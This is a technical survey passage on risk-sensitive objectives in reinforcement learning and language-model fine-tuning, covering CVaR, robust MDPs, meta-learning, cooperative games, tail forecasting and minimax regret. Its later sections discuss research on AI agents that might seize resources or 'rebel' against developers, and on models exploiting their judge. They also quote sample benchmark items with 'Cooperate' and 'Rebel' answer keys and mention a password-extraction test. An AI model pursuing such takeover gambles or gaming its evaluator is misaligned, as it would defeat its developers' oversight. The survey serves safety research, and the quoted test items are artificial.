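How fragile a route is also depends on the type of set. If the adversary can move a fixed total amount of probability between any two outcomes, the sensitivity is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. A route D that returns 6 except on one trip in 10,000, when it returns −94, has a standard deviation of about 1 and a range of 100, compared with 3 and 6 for route C. D is therefore less fragile than C under the first type of set but far more fragile under the second.

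Gotoh and colleagues use this to answer the complaint that robust optimisation is too conservative. Robust optimisation has little to offer if judged by expected cost alone, since it isn't guaranteed to lower the cost on new data and any improvement is likely to be small. They suggest that the developer plot expected cost against sensitivity for uncertainty sets of different sizes and choose a point on the curve. They see no reason why a conventional 95% confidence level should give a good point. Moving from A to B lowers the mean return by 1 and the standard deviation from 9 to 0, which most people would accept. On a flatter part of the curve, the same loss of 1 might barely reduce the standard deviation.

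### Decisions over many steps

In a task with many steps, an outcome is a whole path, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. For a deterministic policy, the CVaR of the total return at 10% therefore equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by changing those transition probabilities. The adversary may base each change on the history so far, but can make no complete path more than ten times as likely.

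A robust Markov decision process gives the adversary a fresh allowance at every step instead. The developer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible transition distributions for each state and action, and the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ).

Repeating this update converges for the same reason that ordinary dynamic programming does. If two estimates of V differ by at most m everywhere, their expected next values under any p differ by at most m, and so do the values after minimizing over p and then maximizing over a. Discounting reduces this bound to γm.

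A limit on whole paths protects against different things than a limit at each step. Suppose a disaster needs two independent faults, one after the other, each with probability 0.1. A tenfold limit on whole paths lets the adversary raise the probability of disaster from 1% to 10%. A tenfold limit at each step lets it make both faults, and hence the disaster, certain. In other cases the limit at each step is stricter. If a robot has a 1% chance of a ruinous slip at each of 20 steps, about 18% of its journeys in training end in ruin. The limit on whole paths then lets the adversary make ruin certain, while the limit at each step lets it raise the probability to about 88%.

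Optimising the CVaR of the total return is harder than solving a robust decision process, and a widely used method for it is wrong. It starts from a correct formula for a fixed policy. If the first state is s with probability p_s, then

CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR at level αζ_s/p_s of the return from s,

where the weights ζ_s sum to one and none exceeds p_s/α. The adversary divides its reweighting between the starting states, and whatever it does not use on the choice of state it can use later. To optimise, Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to choose the best action separately for each state and each risk level, inside the minimum. That step exchanges

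max over policies of ( min over ζ ) for min over ζ of ( max over policies ).

Hau and colleagues show that the two sides can differ. In their counterexample, the system starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, it can either accept 0 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. From the second, it always receives 10. The objective is the average of the worst half of outcomes.

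- A policy that accepts 0 has a worst-half average of 0.
- A policy that gambles has a worst-half average of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.
- The step-by-step method reports 4. It lets the adversary commit to a weight ζ on the first place before the system chooses, and the adversary's best choice is ζ = 0.6.

The true optimum is 0. At ζ = 0.6 the method also scores the gamble and the sure payment equally, so it may select the gamble and report 4 for a policy whose tail average is −14.

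The order matters because a system that knows the adversary's weights can respond to them, while a real policy is fixed before the worst weights are chosen. Von Neumann's theorem allowed the order to be swapped for hazard maps, where the payoff was linear in both players' choices. It does not apply here because it needs the payoff to be concave in the policy, and this payoff is convex. The maximum of a minimum never exceeds the minimum of a maximum, so any error from the swap makes the policy look safer than it is, and a finer grid of risk levels does not fix this.

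Hau and colleagues confirm that the CVaR decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar decomposition for EVaR in earlier work fails even for a fixed policy, and they give a version that is correct for evaluation. For a plain quantile of the return, swapping the optimization over policies with the one over weights causes no error, because both are maximizations and their order doesn't matter. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the CVaR failure to a gap between the value the method assigns to a policy and the policy's actual CVaR.

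A developer can avoid the problem by adding the reward collected so far to the description of the state. This method writes CVaR as an optimised certainty equivalent,

CVaR(G) = max over z of ( z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α ).

For each z, the system maximises an ordinary expectation, and the developer then searches over z. The price is a larger, continuous state space.

### Uncertainty about the transition probabilities

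Robust decision processes take the sets U(s, a) as given, and large sets lead to very cautious policies. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, let data determine how cautious the policy is. They use an inner risk measure to account for random outcomes under known transition probabilities, and an outer one to account for uncertainty about those probabilities, which a Bayesian posterior describes.

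Suppose the robot's developer thinks that A's accident probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. A's mean return is 8.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. If the inner measure is the mean and the outer measure is the average over the worst half of cases, A scores 5.5 and the robot takes B. If experience then shows that the accident probability is 10%, A's score rises to 7 and the robot takes A. Pooling the two cases into a single 10% risk from the start would have hidden the difference between being unsure of the accident probability and knowing that it is 10%.

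Han and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true transition probabilities of the training environment and that their algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy there. They also tested the algorithm in two deliberately simple experiments and an option-hedging application. With a risk-neutral inner measure, they compared it with Q-learning, a standard risk-neutral algorithm, and with two distributionally robust methods. With CVaR as the inner measure, they compared it with an algorithm that applies CVaR at every step. They report advantages in risk-sensitivity and robustness, which is encouraging, though the test problems were small.

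The convergence result also implies that the outer measure has less uncertainty to penalise as training data accumulates, even if the deployment environment is different. A robot that has learned the training streets perfectly gets no protection from the outer measure on streets where the odds have changed. To keep some protection, the developer would have to leave some uncertainty in the model on purpose, and could not determine how much from the training data.

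### Training on the hardest tasks

A developer who can list the conditions a system may meet can apply the tail to tasks instead of single journeys. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, study meta-reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to adapt quickly to new tasks. They replace the average over tasks with

CVaR over tasks of ( expected return within the task ).

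This makes optimisation easier in one respect, because a policy cannot change how often each task comes up. Ordinary CVaR training learns from the worst journeys in each batch, and changing the policy changes which journeys occur. The usual technique for reducing noise, which compares each return with a learned estimate of value, can then bias the gradient so badly that it points the wrong way. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this bias disappears at the task level.

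Training on only the worst 5% of tasks still leaves a shortage of data, because it discards 95% of each batch. The RoML algorithm instead learns which tasks produce low returns and samples those more often. In a navigation test where the amount of rain varied by task, a robot could cross a short, slippery bridge or take a longer, safer path. A robot trained with VariBAD, a standard method, learned to try the bridge and occasionally fell. One trained with RoML took the long path and had a higher average return over the worst 1% of tasks, with a competitive mean over all tasks.

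The larger tests used simulated bodies that had to run or walk while their mass, shape or goal varied. The table gives the average return over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks for three versions of a running cheetah.

| What varies | VariBAD (average over tasks) | Training only on the worst tasks in each batch | RoML with VariBAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |
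| Ten physical variables, second version | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 |

Across 30 training runs per experiment, RoML improved the tail average in all 18 comparisons with its baselines, though some gains were tiny, such as 1,141 against 1,140 in one cheetah test. It improved the mean in only five of the 18, but those five show that caution about hard tasks doesn't have to reduce average performance.

The middle column shows that training on an objective does not guarantee a good result on it. Training directly on the tail produced far worse tail results than training on the average did, and more training steps did not fix this. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the smaller effective batch may be responsible. RoML avoids this failure, but it needs control over the training tasks and a known distribution of tasks, so it prepares the system for heavy bodies or wet bridges only because the developer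 thought of them. RoML is also risk-neutral about chance outcomes within a task. If every street had the odds of route A, every task would average 7 on A, and the robot would keep taking it.

In *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) tested task-level robustness on tasks from outside the training set. They started from MAML, which looks for initial parameters from which a model can adapt with a few examples. Ordinary MAML minimises the average loss over the training languages. Their minimax version lets an adversary choose the weights on the languages. Their Neyman–Pearson version minimises the average subject to a ceiling r on the loss in each language. Each language has a penalty weight that grows while its loss is above r and shrinks when it is below.

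The target languages came from under-represented families, 14 of them for labelling parts of speech and 8 for answering questions. Ponti and colleagues report modest but consistent gains in average performance and mixed results for the lowest-scoring language. Training for the worst case therefore improved the average more reliably than the worst case. A likely reason is that the adversary could only reweight training languages, and the part-of-speech collection covers 18 of the world's 245 language families, so the worst language at test time may not resemble any mixture of the training languages. The training game is also non-convex, so the optimiser finds only an approximate local solution.

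### When the uncertainty is another agent

In *The Price of Paranoia*, however, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue that caution can destroy cooperation when the source of uncertainty is a partner who also learns. Their main example is the Stag Hunt. If both hunters go for the stag, they get 5 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −5, and hunting hare yields 2 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 10q − 5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent cooperates when q is at least 0.7.

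An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% acts as if its partner were up to ten times as likely to fail to hunt stag. It tolerates a failure rate of 3% instead of 30%, so it hunts stag only when q is at least 0.97. Suppose a partner hunts stag 95% of the time and otherwise experiments. Hunting stag then yields 4.5 on average, against 2 for hare, but the cautious agent still hunts hare. If both agents reason this way, ordinary experimentation is enough to end their cooperation.

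Ganguly and colleagues prove a version of this result with a penalty on the standard deviation. At a penalty weight of 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.78. (Their printed approximation divides the increase by the payoff spread of 10 once too often, which makes the effect look much smaller.) They conclude that an agent should be robust in how it learns, not in how it values returns. They multiply the learning signal for hunting stag by

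1/(1 + β · q̂(1 − q̂)),

where q̂ is a running estimate of the partner's cooperation, so an unpredictable partner has less influence.

The learning signal depends on how each reward compares with a baseline, such as the agent's recent average, and this remedy works only for some baselines. With β = 1 and a baseline of 4, damping lowers the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.65, but with a baseline of 1 it raises the threshold to about 0.72. Damping therefore protects cooperation that is already going well but makes lost cooperation harder to recover.

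The experiments support the remedy only weakly. With β = 1, the agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time, against about 63% for a standard algorithm and 10% with β = −1. But the partner chose its strategy at random and did not learn, so these runs did not test cooperation between two learners. If the random choice favored neither action, the partner hunted stag about half the time, and hunting hare would have been the better reply at the payoffs above. The labels for β = 1 also conflict. It is called risk-seeking in the main experiment but risk-averse in a further comparison, where it reportedly did badly under heavy noise.

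The argument against caution is sound in the Stag Hunt, but it depends on which action is safe. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players share a reward but each loses some payoff through its own effort. In one example, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4. A player who works therefore gets 0.6 for certain, while a free-rider gets 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral player free-rides when the partner works at least 60% of the time. A player maximizing CVaR at 10% free-rides only when the partner works at least 96% of the time. The same tenfold reweighting of bad outcomes that stopped players from hunting stag pushes both players to work in this game.

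Qu and colleagues use the entropic form, in which an adversary distorts the partner's strategy subject to a KL penalty. They prove that in two-player games of this kind, the difference in effort costs is at most δ in every equilibrium once risk aversion exceeds a constant divided by δ². In a second example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance a. Each pushes with average force a/(3 − τε), where τ is risk aversion and ε is the randomness in the robots' actions. Risk-neutral robots push with a/3 each, but the force that maximises their expected utility is 2a/5. They reach this force at τε = 0.5, and more risk aversion makes them push too hard.

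The SRPO algorithm trains an adversary for each agent and keeps it close to the real partner's current behaviour. In a kitchen game with a small penalty for every movement, agents trained with the standard algorithm IPPO learned to let a partner do the work, and two such free-riders did badly when paired together. SRPO agents shared the work, scored higher in training and did about as well with unfamiliar partners. SRPO also gave steadier results with new partners in the card game Hanabi and raised joint accuracy in all six pairings of language models in a small debate test.

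In Tag, where two chasers try to catch a runner, SRPO scored slightly lower than IPPO in training but held up much better with an unfamiliar teammate or runner. The main experiments compared SRPO only with IPPO, so they don't show whether training with a varied population of partners would have done as well.

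## Language models trained with risk-sensitive objectives

Developers usually finish training a language model with preference fine-tuning. A reward model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, and the developer then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first term is an average, so rare bad outputs count for little. If an ordinary response scores 1 and a harmful one −10, a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000 loses only 0.0011 on average, and a tiny improvement in style everywhere else would make up for it. The KL penalty isn't a tail-risk term, because it measures only how far the model has moved from its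 starting point, and a harmful response that is as likely as before adds nothing to it.

"Risk-averse" training of language models can mean giving extra weight to the model's own worst outputs, or it can mean teaching the model to choose cautiously between gambles, for example to prefer a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100. Neither kind of training guarantees the result of the other. For example, a model that turns down the coin flip may still insult one user in 10,000.

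### Giving more weight to bad outputs

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) was an early attempt at the first aim. Its method, RA-RLHF, replaces expected reward with CVaR, so that training concentrates on the generations with the lowest rewards. The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small, old models. The risk-averse models behaved more cautiously on negative and toxic prompts, and reportedly also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. The second result is odd, because no model can have a higher expected reward than one that truly maximises it. Either the ordinary training stopped short of its optimum, or the two models incurred different KL penalties. RA-RLHF also requires the developer to fix the CVaR level before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this and proposes a model that takes the level as an input.

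Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, start from a version of preference fine-tuning without a reward model. Two players each choose a policy and respond to the same prompt, and a judge gives the probability that the first response is better. Each player tries to win as often as possible, less a KL penalty. At equilibrium the model is a best reply to itself, and the probability of a response is

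π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(score(y)/β),

where score(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Horwitz and colleagues replace this average with the CVaR or entropic score of the same probabilities.

Suppose that response A beats every rival with probability 0.6. Response B beats three-quarters of its rivals with probability 0.9 and always loses to the rest, so its average win probability is 0.675. CVaR at 25% gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0, while the entropic score with a risk parameter of 10 gives A 0.6 and B about 0.14. If β is 0.1 and the two responses were equally likely initially, optimizing the average makes B about twice as likely as A, whereas optimizing CVaR makes A about 400 times as likely as B.

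Developers normally solve this kind of game by training one model against itself, which takes much less compute than training two. This works because one player's gain is the other's loss. Risk aversion seems to break this condition, since both players may dislike the same gamble. If a coin flip decides whether the payoff is 0 or 1, the worst half of outcomes averages 0 for the player who receives it and −1 for the player who pays it, so their scores no longer sum to zero.

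Horwitz and colleagues show that a single model is still enough, provided that both players use the same risk measure R.

1. The judge's two probabilities sum to one, so the chance that response a beats a rival Y is 1 minus the chance that Y beats a.
2. Adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its CVaR or entropic score by exactly that amount. Hence R(Pr(a beats Y)) = 1 + R(−Pr(Y beats a)).
3. The left side is the first player's score for a, and the last term is the second player's score for a. They differ by 1 for every response.
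4. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the equilibrium formula, so both players face the same problem.

The printed definition of a risk measure has contradictory signs, so nothing satisfies it as written, but the argument depends only on the property in step 2. The proof of fast convergence also requires β to be large compared with the distortion the risk measure introduces.

The tail in this game consists of rival responses to a single prompt, so a rare prompt that brings out a harmful response gets no extra weight. Horwitz and colleagues also consider a risk measure over prompts, but they note that it affects only the course of training and not the equilibrium for each prompt. This holds if a model can fit every prompt separately. But a real model shares its parameters across prompts and may have to give up some quality on one to improve another, in which case the weight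 given to each prompt affects the result.

### How large the gain is

The experiments fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B, a small model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with labels for helpfulness and harm. A model won a comparison only if the judge preferred its response and a separate cost model rated that response safer. None of the four groups of test prompts appeared in training. The table gives each model's average win rate, in per cent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each group.

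| Training objective | Random | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Most severe harms | Mildest harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, with one rival response | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, risk parameter 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, risk parameter 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst 25% of rivals | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% of rivals | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

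Horwitz and colleagues call the risk-adjusted methods "Pareto-dominant", meaning at least as good on every measure and better on some. In the table this is true only of the entropic model with a parameter of 10. The other three did slightly worse than the risk-neutral baseline on both groups of unsafe prompts. They trained models at four entropic settings and three CVaR levels, so some of the best model's lead may come from selecting it after seeing the results. The samples are also small. The worst 12.5% of 100 random prompts is about 12 prompts, and the reported spreads there (12.3 points for the baseline and 9.5 for the best model) are about as large as the gap between the two models.

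The baseline is also a poor match because it compared each response with one rival, while the risk-sensitive models used eight, since a worst quarter can't be computed from a single sample. An appendix adds risk-neutral models that also used eight rivals. On random prompts these were "largely indistinguishable" from the risk-sensitive models, so most of the ten-point gain in that column probably came from the extra samples. A gap remained on the conflict prompts and on the most severe harms, where the eight-rival neutral models did badly on more prompts. This gap is the paper's best evidence for the risk measure itself.

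The effect was smaller on average. On random prompts, the best entropic model won 82.2% of its comparisons with the starting model, and its safety win rates were 1 to 3 points above those of the neutral version. Its preference win rate did not fall, but the same judge supplied preferences in training and scored them in the test, so a model that exploited the judge's errors would still have scored well. The safety result is more trustworthy because the cost model that scored safety was not used in training. A simpler method that gave fixed extra weight to severe prompts scored a few points lower.

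Horwitz and colleagues also report that when risk-sensitive models responded several times to the same prompt, the variance of their win rate was three to five times lower than for the starting model and an earlier risk-neutral model. The neutral models with eight rivals fell in between, so extra samples account for part of this reduction too. Some of it also follows from winning more often. If each response either wins or loses, a model that wins half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that wins nine times in ten has a variance of 0.09. Low variance also doesn't show that the responses are good, since a model that gave the same bad answer every time would have no variance.

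### Training a model so that its failures can be forecast

A tail objective can't give weight to failures that never appear before deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a dangerous request on one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably miss that failure, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred cases.

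Their starting point is a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each test prompt gets a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response, usually on a transformed scale. Let S(τ) be the share of prompts that score above τ. The method assumes that in the upper tail

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

fits this line to the highest few test scores, and extends it. The forecast of the score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

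Suppose one test prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3. Each factor of ten adds 1, so the line predicts that one prompt in a million will score above 6. Now suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind that always scores 9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast of 6 will be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction for all eleven language models they tested on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations. The method under-predicted the highest probability that a response would open with an offensive word.

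Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is random noise that depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from scale, so training can't remove it. The second arises when the tail doesn't follow a straight line. The third comes from rare kinds of prompt that the test lacks. The last two depend on the model, so they train the model to make its tail easier to forecast.

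Each training step randomly splits a large pool of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. It fits the line to the test set, then measures the line's error on the highest scores in the deployment set, at ranks too rare for the test set to reach. This error is differentiable in the model's parameters, so it can serve directly as the training loss.

A model could lower this loss by becoming more dangerous. In the example, if the score that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds rose from 3 to 3.75, the line would correctly predict 9 at one in a million, but the model would be no safer. To discourage this, Schwarzer and Niekum use the gradient of a prompt's score only when following it would lower that score. The loss can then push the rare 9 down towards the line, but it doesn't push the common 3 up. The safeguard is incomplete because prompts share parameters, so lowering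 one score may raise another.

The first main test was a password game, in which a model must never reveal a password from its instructions. Training for forecastability cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. Training directly to minimise risk and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut it by a factor of less than 6. Direct risk training can lower every score by the same factor, which leaves the shape of the tail unchanged. Training for forecastability reduced the worst-case risk about as much as direct risk training did, and it changed the model's first word on ordinary prompts far less.

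In the second test, an agent crossed a grid with rare traps. Forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but simply maximising expected return did about as well. After the forecasts were corrected, forecastability training cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for maximising expected return. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of forecastability training reduced the squared error of Qwen3-0.6B by a median factor of 3.3, so the typical error on the transformed scale was a little over half its original size.

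A good forecast is useful to a developer who can still decide not to deploy. But the forecast covers only the harm that the risk score measures, and the training works on rare kinds of prompt only if the larger pool contains some. In the main experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. A safety rule that appears after training would need a new score, and the tail of that score's distribution might have any shape.

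### Training a model to turn down gambles

The second aim concerns agents whose goals may conflict with those of their developers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal behind it, which comes from Thornley and MacAskill. An agent that maximises expected resources might prefer a small chance of seizing a vast amount to any payment that people could afford. A sufficiently risk-averse agent would take the payment. The proposed target is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. A CARA agent values a gamble by the entropic score with a risk parameter α. The outcomes here are sums of money that the agent receives, whereas for Horwitz and colleagues they measured the quality of the model's output. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the value in these experiments, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38. If the agent has a probability q of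 ending up with nothing, the gamble is worth at most −100 · log q dollars however large the prize, which is about $69 for a coin flip. Such an agent would therefore be cheap to pay, since even a 99.9% chance of owning everything on Earth would be worth less than $700 to it.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn this attitude from small gambles and keep it for enormous ones. A developer can't safely train an agent on real choices with enormous stakes, so any caution there has to carry over from smaller ones. Each question asks the model to imagine that it is an agent with its own bank account, and that its creators offer it a choice of prizes. In one example the balance is $70,000:

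| Option | Outcomes | Expected gain | CARA value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cooperate" | gain $28,000 with probability 0.86, lose $70,000 with probability 0.14 | $14,280 | about −$69,803 |
| "Rebel" | gain $890,000 with probability 0.78, lose $70,000 with probability 0.22 | $678,800 | about −$69,849 |

The correct answer is the first option. The CARA values imply an extremely risk-averse target at these stakes, since an agent that followed the formula would pay almost its entire balance to avoid either gamble. It prefers the first only because a loss is less likely. A model could therefore answer correctly by always choosing the option with the smaller chance of a loss, without having learned any particular degree of caution. A separate set of questions tests for this by making the most cautious option wrong.

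Training used prizes of up to $100. The hardest questions had prizes of up to $10⁷⁷, with a note that these figures stood for correspondingly vast resources.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions in which the best options tie | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
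| Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal state as it runs | 39% |

Other models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave similar results. The gain is large for such a narrow set of training examples, but the best versions still chose the risky option about a third of the time, which Zhang and colleagues accept is much too often for a safeguard. A reward model trained on the same material scored the risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising the right answer was much easier than producing it.

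The low starting rate seems typical of that model. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much untrained models discount a gamble relative to its expected value. Qwen3 8B valued gambles within 4% of their expected value at stakes from $10 to $10 million. The discounts for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at the highest. The CARA target, by contrast, would discount a coin flip with an expected value of $10 million by more than 99.99%.

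The learned caution carried over in part to GPU-hours, lives saved and money for a user. The proposal depends on transfer to GPU-hours, because an agent could use computing power for its own ends. Transfer to a user's money is less welcome, because an adviser that valued every coin flip at $69 or less would be bad for a user who wants good long-term returns.

Dhoot and colleagues found that some of the effect of this training depends on the form of the question. They used the same recipes on newer models, then tested whether the models could make the choice within a longer task, through a tool call, from probabilities expressed in words, or by dividing a budget freely. Two Qwen models trained with the earlier methods gave the right answer only 46% to 57% of the time. When they no longer had a fixed menu of options, these models often put the whole budget on the gamble.

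Their alternative starts from a written character description, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model given the description supervises a copy without it on open-ended decisions that have no numerical menus. Using the best of twelve descriptions, the two Qwen models scored 90% and 95% on the changed questions. The earlier methods did as well or better on two Gemma models, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was unintended.

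None of these experiments gave a model anything to win or lose. "Cooperate" and "rebel" are labels in the answer key, and the example question mentions neither, so a 30% rate of risky answers does not measure how often a model would rebel. A model might gamble with imaginary money and still refuse to deceive anyone, or answer a quiz cautiously but take risks when it controls real accounts. The questions also state every probability, whereas an agent deciding whether to seize resources would have to estimate its own chance of success. Risk aversion would not deter an agent that wrongly believed it could not fail.

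## Objectives for risks that are never revealed

The gambles in those experiments had stated probabilities, but for some deployment risks, nobody knows the odds, or even that the hazard exists, until after the system has acted.

### What advance knowledge is worth

In the hazard table, the hazard lies on exactly one route and lowers its return by 12. A robot that learns the location before it leaves takes B if the hazard is on A and takes A otherwise, so it earns at least 6. Without that information, the robot can guarantee an expected return of 2 by choosing among the three routes with equal probability, while always taking A can return −5. Knowing the location raises the worst-case expected return by 4 for a robot that can randomise and by 11 for one that must commit to a single route.

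The general rule is

max over π of ( min over h of J(π, h) ) ≤ min over h of ( max over π of J(π, h) ).

The left side is the best guarantee for a system that chooses its policy π before an adversary chooses the hazard h. The right side is the guarantee for a system that chooses afterwards. The inequality holds because, under each hazard, the return of any policy π is at most that of the best policy for that hazard. The lowest return of π is therefore at most the lowest return of a system that always picks the best policy for the hazard. This is true for every π, including the one with the best guarantee.

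Telling the robot the odds of each hazard location, but not the location itself, leaves the guarantee at 2, because the adversary can choose the least favourable odds, under which every route averages 2. A sensor that finds the hazard before each trip raises the guarantee to 6. If the three locations are equally likely, the robot averages about 6.7 with the sensor and at most 3 without it.

### Learning from the first accident

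A developer without such a sensor might let the robot learn from experience. Suppose it takes A until something goes wrong and then switches to B. If the hazard is on A, the robot earns −5 on the first trip and 6 on every later one. Over 100 trips, that averages 5.89, almost as good as knowing the hazard's location from the start.

But the robot has to survive the first trip, and someone has to notice the loss. If the hazard wrecks the robot, no later trips can make up for it. If the robot instead damages a cable under the road on each trip, the logged reward may still be 7, and the robot will keep taking A.

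Randomising before every trip doesn't prevent irreversible damage either. A robot that picks one route at random and keeps to it has a two-in-three chance of avoiding a fatal hazard for good, but if it picks again before every trip, its chance of surviving ten trips is less than 2%.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that such traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. For example, a system might face two identical doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per day and the other to a room with no reward and no exit. It has no evidence about which is which before it enters one, so in at least one of the two arrangements it has at most an even chance of choosing the good door. In that arrangement, its expected regret is at least one-half per day from the time the best policy would have entered the good door, and later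 learning cannot reduce it.

### Minimising the largest regret

Minimax regret gives little weight to deployments in which every policy does badly. If a flood lowers the return of every route to −20, for example, worst-case return no longer distinguishes between policies, but their ranking by regret stays the same.

Always taking A has a worst regret of 11, but randomising can reduce this. If the robot takes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its expected regrets are

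- 11a + c when the hazard is on A,
- 13b + 2c when it is on B,
- b + 14c when it is on C.

With a = 14/36 and b = c = 11/36, all three equal 165/36, or about 4.58. No mix has a lower worst regret, because under the odds of 5/12, 1/3 and 1/4 that made every route average 2, every route, and therefore every mix, has an average regret of about 4.58.

| What the robot does | Return, hazard on A | Return, hazard on B | Return, hazard on C | Worst regret |
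| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns the location first | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Always takes A | −5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixes the routes equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Mixes them 14 : 11 : 11 | 1.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 4.58 |

The regret mix earns 0.58 less than the equal mix when the hazard is on A and 0.42 more otherwise. This is a reasonable exchange if the developer cares about missed opportunities, but not if a return below 2 would be a disaster.

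Regret also counts missing an unusually high return as if it were a loss. Suppose there is another deployment with no hazard, where route C happens to return 35. If the robot must commit to one route, its worst regret is then 28 with A, 29 with B and 14 with C. To minimize its worst regret it should take C, even though C has the lowest worst-case return of the three, at −7. A developer who trains for regret therefore has to check that the largest regrets come from harm rather than from missed high returns.

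### Goals that training rarely tells apart

A change of conditions can also reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that just runs to the corner does very well. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal instead of the true one.

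Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each possible situation a level and scale returns between 0 and 1. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal has a return on the true goal more than C below the best possible. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

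Suppose training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, such a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly at deployment and fall more than βC short of the best true return there, as the proof shows by constructing one.

1. In each C-distinguishing level, choose a behaviour that is best for the proxy and more than C short of the best for the true goal. In every other level, choose any behaviour that is best for the proxy. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can do all of this.
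2. In training, this policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others. Its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. At deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, and so more than βC on average.

If the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000, an agent that runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of deployment mazes and C is 0.9, the same agent loses more than 0.855 on average.

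The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, since training could also find a mouse that looks for cheese. The danger comes from levels that are rare in training, combined with imperfect optimisation, or from levels that never appear in training. Averaging alone is not the cause, because a policy that exactly maximised average return would be optimal in every level with a positive probability in training, however small.

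Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of the levels, including the deployment distribution.

1. A policy that can see the level can follow the best behaviour for each one. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
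3. Its average regret under any distribution is then also at most ε. Because one policy can be best in every level at once, this average is exactly its shortfall from the best achievable return.

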